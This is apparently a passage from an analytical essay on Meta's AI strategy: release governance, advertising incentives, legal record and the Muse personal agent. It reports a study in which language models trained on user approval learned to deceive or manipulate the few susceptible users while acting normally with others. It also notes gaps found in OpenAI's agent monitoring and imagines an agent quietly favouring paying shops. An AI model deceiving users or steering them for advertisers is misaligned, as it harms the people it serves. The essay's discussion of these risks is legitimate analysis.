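Who makes that judgement therefore matters a great deal. Under Meta's framework, the decision belongs to the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to him. Zuckerberg's plan would have independent directors review releases, but the essay does not say plainly that they could block them. If they could, they would be a stronger check than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which leadership can override. Zuckerberg's control of the company also gives him great influence over who sits on its board. He is right, though, that the chief executives of rival labs also have extensive authority over releases.

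Meta differs most clearly from the other three companies on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to sign it. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Meta still has to obey the Act, so its refusal does not prove that its models are less safe.

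### Decisions about releases

The labs differ more in what they do than in their safety frameworks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for hacking ability under the company's own rules. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Platformer describes this as the first time an AI company had publicly limited its internal use of a model. Anthropic had earlier released Mythos to selected cyber defenders before offering it more widely, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 Sol.

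Zuckerberg, by contrast, warns in his essay against delaying American releases by even a month. Newton, writing in Platformer, objects that by this reasoning precaution becomes a safety hazard, and the world is safest when Meta can carry out its plans unimpeded.

The contrast is real but smaller than the quotations suggest. Zuckerberg was writing about government policy and allowed for exceptions, and he says Meta delayed Muse for extra safety checks. Meta's framework allows the company to release a model to a small group of vetted outsiders and to give defenders early access, much as Anthropic did with Mythos.

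OpenAI's restraint followed a serious failure. Mowshowitz praised the new restrictions on Astra but called the Hugging Face attack "a complete failure of safety culture" that OpenAI had yet to acknowledge. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents. The restrictions on Astra were temporary, and OpenAI has since released it to the public.

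A lab that first releases a model to selected customers can widen access gradually, or withdraw it if something goes wrong. Meta can do neither once it publishes a model's weights, so it needs more confidence before an open release than its rivals need before a staged one. This makes an unexplained incident with an earlier version of the same model harder to excuse.

### Pressure from employees and government

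Some AI lab employees want to move more slowly than their employers do. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to develop a framework for slowing the pace of AI development, with governance and oversight. According to Platformer, the signatories included Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research. Her signature shows that at least one senior member of Meta's research staff is concerned about speed, but not how common that view is there. The statement is as much a criticism of the race among all the labs as of Zuckerberg's plans.

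The White House has since set requirements that apply to Meta and its rivals. On 3 December 2026, it announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

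The commitments are voluntary, but they could lead to the audits of its safety framework that the Index had advised Meta to establish. An auditor could also examine what happened in August without waiting for Meta to publish its account. It is less certain how much outside scrutiny Meta's open-weight models will receive. According to Reuters, the Trump administration told developers in August that such models would be exempt from a separate voluntary safety-testing scheme it was planning.

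## What Meta's advertising business suggests about a personal agent

Because Meta makes nearly all of its money from advertisers, its personal agent could serve users badly and still pass a safety audit, which would look for dangerous capabilities and weak controls.

Meta's advertising revenue is the number of ads it shows multiplied by their average price. Meta can show people more ads when they spend more time in its apps, and it can charge more for each ad when it knows more about them, because advertisers pay for the likelihood of a sale. An agent that reads its user's email and remembers their worries could help Meta do both. It could also make the purchase for the user, which a feed of posts cannot do.

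Suppose someone asks an agent for running shoes, and one of several suitable shops pays Meta for sales. The agent can favor that shop just by listing its shoes first. The user gets a decent pair and never hears about the cheaper one. Nobody at Meta would have to plan this. If the company tested several versions of the agent and kept whichever earned the most, small biases like this would build up, and the agent's goals would drift away from its user's.

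### Zuckerberg's four uses of AI

Three months before the 2025 letter, Zuckerberg described Meta's plans for AI in openly commercial terms. He told Stratechery's Ben Thompson in *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* (May 2025) that Meta saw four main opportunities.

The simplest use Zuckerberg saw for AI was better advertising. A business would say what result it wanted and what it would pay, connect its bank account, and leave Meta to make the ads, find the audience and measure the results. Another was increasing engagement, the time and attention people give to Meta's apps. AI would get better at recommending posts and would increasingly create them. Zuckerberg expected people to work less as productivity rose and to spend more time on feeds like Meta's. He also wanted AI to handle sales and customer support for businesses on WhatsApp and Meta's other messaging services,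 with Meta taking a fee on the extra sales.

Only the last of the four was an assistant that people would use directly. Zuckerberg said that if Meta AI kept growing, eventually "it'll be recommending products, people will be paying for subscriptions and things like that".

Zuckerberg was listing the opportunities from the easiest to the most distant, so the order does not show that he cared least about the assistant. The remark about products matters more because it concerns the assistant itself. So does his explanation of why Meta had never built a cloud business. He said extra AI chips had always earned more when Meta used them for recommendations or ads, whereas the 2026 essay calls for most computing power to serve goals that people set for themselves.

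Dylan Matthews attacked the vision in Vox a week after the 2025 letter, in *Mark Zuckerberg's unbelievably bleak AI vision* (2025). He opened with the question Steve Jobs asked when recruiting John Sculley, then president of Pepsi, to Apple: did Sculley want to sell sugared water for the rest of his life, or have a chance to change the world? The question is awkward for Meta, which had just hired some of the world's best AI researchers and had told Thompson it would use AI to improve its ads and feeds. But this is a criticism of Meta's ambition, and an unambitious product doesn't necessarily work against the people who use it.

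### Whether use proves benefit

Thompson reminded Zuckerberg that he had cut back on video in Meta's apps in 2017 because he wanted people to feel good about using them, but that video was now everywhere. Zuckerberg replied that he had made mistakes in that period by deferring to "so-called experts". He said that when an expert calls something bad and its users call it good, the users are probably right "9 times out of 10".

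This view makes some sense, because people usually know more about their own lives than a researcher does, and an agent that kept overruling them would be unbearable. In *Zuckerberg's Dystopian AI Vision*, a response to the interview, Mowshowitz objected that Zuckerberg assumes any choice a company talks people into is good for them, "no matter how distorted you make the landscape".

If a company has spent years tuning an app to keep someone scrolling, their continued scrolling mostly shows that the tuning worked. Better evidence of the app's value to them would come from choices it had less chance to shape, such as whether they return after a month away. Mowshowitz thinks Meta could build AI friends and therapists that help people flourish, but he doesn't expect it to.

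A controlled experiment supports part of his worry. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, to win approval from simulated users in settings that included therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models learned to deceive or manipulate users whenever that earned approval. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with almost everyone else. Extra safety training helped in some settings and backfired in others.

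The users were simulated and the models were far weaker than Muse. Outsiders don't know how much weight Meta gives to users' approval when it trains its agent. But the experiment had no advertisers, which suggests that removing ads would not be enough to keep an agent honest. The experiment also shows how a serious fault could escape notice in a product that nearly everyone likes.

### The money behind the essay

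Zuckerberg's 2026 essay does not discuss Meta's advertising business. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, found that the words "advertising", "Facebook", "Instagram", "subscription" and "profit" never appear in it. A philosophical essay need not cover a company's finances, but Zuckerberg promises in this one that agents will serve people's goals and "not ours". He does not answer a question PPC Land raises about whose goals would take priority when a customer's agent interacts with Meta's own advertising system.

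Meta (2026) reported second-quarter advertising revenue of $59.36 billion. Third-quarter advertising revenue was $63.06 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | $59.36 billion | $63.06 billion |
| Advertising as a share of all revenue | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Ads shown, compared with a year earlier | up 14% | up 10% |
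| Average price per ad, compared with a year earlier | up 12% | up 14% |
| Capital spending | $31.08 billion | $34.91 billion |
| Free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) | $0.78 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Meta is therefore showing more ads and charging more for each one. It is spending the proceeds on AI as fast as they come in. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the company expected capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year, and that investors wanted to know how this would pay off. Meta's long-term debt rose by about $25 billion in the first half of 2026.

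These figures show how much Meta depends on advertising and how much pressure it is under to earn a return on AI, but not that Muse will carry ads. A company with this much advertising revenue could afford to run an ad-free agent for years. Meta has been patient with WhatsApp, though its patience may have limits. Zuckerberg told Thompson that almost 3 billion people used the service, that it brought in much less than Facebook or Instagram, and that AI salespeople would help to change this.

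### Meta's past conduct

Meta has used conversations with its older assistant, Meta AI, for advertising. In October 2025 the company announced that from 16 December it would use these conversations to personalise the posts and ads that people see. Someone who had chatted about hiking, for instance, might get ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about some sensitive subjects, including health, religion and politics, to target ads.

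Meta's rules for chatbots have also caused alarm. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an internal document had permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, said the passages were mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

Courts have dealt mostly with Meta's social networks. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had deceived people about the safety of its platforms and helped enable the sexual exploitation of minors. Brandtzaeg (2026), in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, notes that the case brought a $375 million penalty and that a judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million days before the essay came out. The money would go into a fund to address harm from Meta's products.

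In August, Meta settled with a group of state attorneys general over the safety of young users. Gerut put the cost at about $18 billion over ten years, depending on cooperation from TikTok and YouTube. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. A jury had found more than 43 million violations. Meta plans to appeal.

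Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. A settlement is not a finding of fault, and the $25 billion penalty may not survive the appeal. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Muse is open only to adults, so evidence about children on social media applies to it only indirectly. The jury's finding that Meta misled people about safety is the most relevant, because Muse's users have to trust much of what Meta says about its privacy.

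The penalties may also improve Meta's behaviour. The settlement with the states cut its third-quarter operating income from $22.9 billion to $13 billion, which gives executives a reason to be careful with a product that can spend people's money.

### What Muse does differently

Roy Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights until March 2025, asked in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026) what the real downsides of the free versions promised in the essay would be. He argued that ad-funded products have long amplified scams and discrimination, and that the public should not trust an assistant "that can be paid to steer you toward advertisers' preferred recommendations". He considered charging people to remove the ads "not much better". He also wondered how many of the employees who used to watch for such problems had survived Meta's layoffs.

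Muse came out four weeks later and does not fit his description. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that Muse contains no ads and that Meta promises to keep users' conversations away from its advertising systems. Muse is free to use, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. Each person's agent and data are kept in a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer that other people's agents cannot reach. A program called Sentinel controls the agent's access to the internet and asks the user before the agent does anything consequential.

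Constantin points out, though, that the promise about advertising is a policy and not a technical limit, and Meta could change it. Meta can also use people's queries unless they turn that option off, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that David Singleton, the vice president responsible for engineering Meta's consumer AI products, acknowledged that the company could technically look inside users' virtual machines, although its policies forbid this.

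The private mode that Zuckerberg promised is supposed to remove that possibility. It was not ready when Muse launched, and Meta aimed to release it before the end of 2026. Meta introduced a similar mode for its chatbot in May, called Incognito Chat. It processes messages in an environment that Meta says it cannot see into, as The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* explains. Cross-Border Data Forum, which publishes legal analysis, called Incognito Chat the most significant structural change in consumer chatbot privacy in two years. An agent is a harder case because it is useful largely for what it remembers, and Incognito Chat deletes conversations by default.

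A private mode would make it much harder for Meta to target ads using what people tell their agents, but it would not rule out bias in the agent. Meta could train a model to favour certain shops without reading users' messages, and a commission on sales would give it a reason to do so even if Muse never showed an ad.

The paid plans address the incentive more directly. Dividing Meta's second-quarter advertising revenue by its 3.6 billion daily users gives about $5.50 per person a month, so a subscriber paying $20 a month brings in more than three times as much as the average user. Advertisers pay far more than that average to reach American users, so the gap is smaller where Muse is available. Bell (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more per user than Meta's apps. If subscriptions provide that money,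 Meta will have less need to sell influence over what people buy. But Meta would need almost a billion subscribers at $20 a month to match its advertising revenue, and Zuckerberg wants billions of people to have the free version.

He also argues that people will not adopt an agent they distrust. Meta's own history counts against this theory, since the number of people using its apps each day grew by 3% in the year to June 2026 despite the scandals and trials. But people may well be more cautious about an agent that pays with their card than about an app that shows them videos, which would give Meta a stronger reason to behave well.

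Some of Meta's rivals face the same temptation. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for US users on its free and cheapest paid plans, and Google has long earned most of its revenue from advertising. A user worried about conflicts of interest would therefore need to look at how each company makes money, not just avoid Meta.

Muse is too new for its record to settle the argument, but researchers could give many Muse accounts the same shopping list and check whether the agent favours shops that pay Meta over equally good ones that do not. Repeating the test every few months would show whether its recommendations were changing.

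### An agent with no advertisers

Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, who studies media innovation at the University of Oslo, has a criticism that would apply even if Muse passed every such test. He accepts that a single centralised superintelligence would be dangerous, but thinks Zuckerberg treats society as billions of individuals pursuing separate goals. Climate change and pandemics require people to decide and act together, and giving everyone a better personal assistant does not make that happen.

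Brandtzaeg is particularly concerned about what he and his colleagues call "AI individualism", a shift from relying on other people to relying on AI agents. Someone who once asked a neighbour or a colleague for advice can now ask a chatbot, which is always available and never needs a favour in return. Each exchange may be better for the person asking, but he fears that acquaintances who used to help one another will gradually lose touch. He grants that an agent could be a lifeline for isolated people.

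The evidence for this is suggestive so far. Brandtzaeg cites research linking heavy chatbot use with greater loneliness and less socialising, but lonely people may simply use chatbots more. Zuckerberg told Thompson that AI should add to people's friendships rather than replace them, for example by reminding them what is happening in their friends' lives and helping them make plans. An agent could do that, but success would mean users putting down their phones and going out, which is an unusual goal for a company that sells attention.
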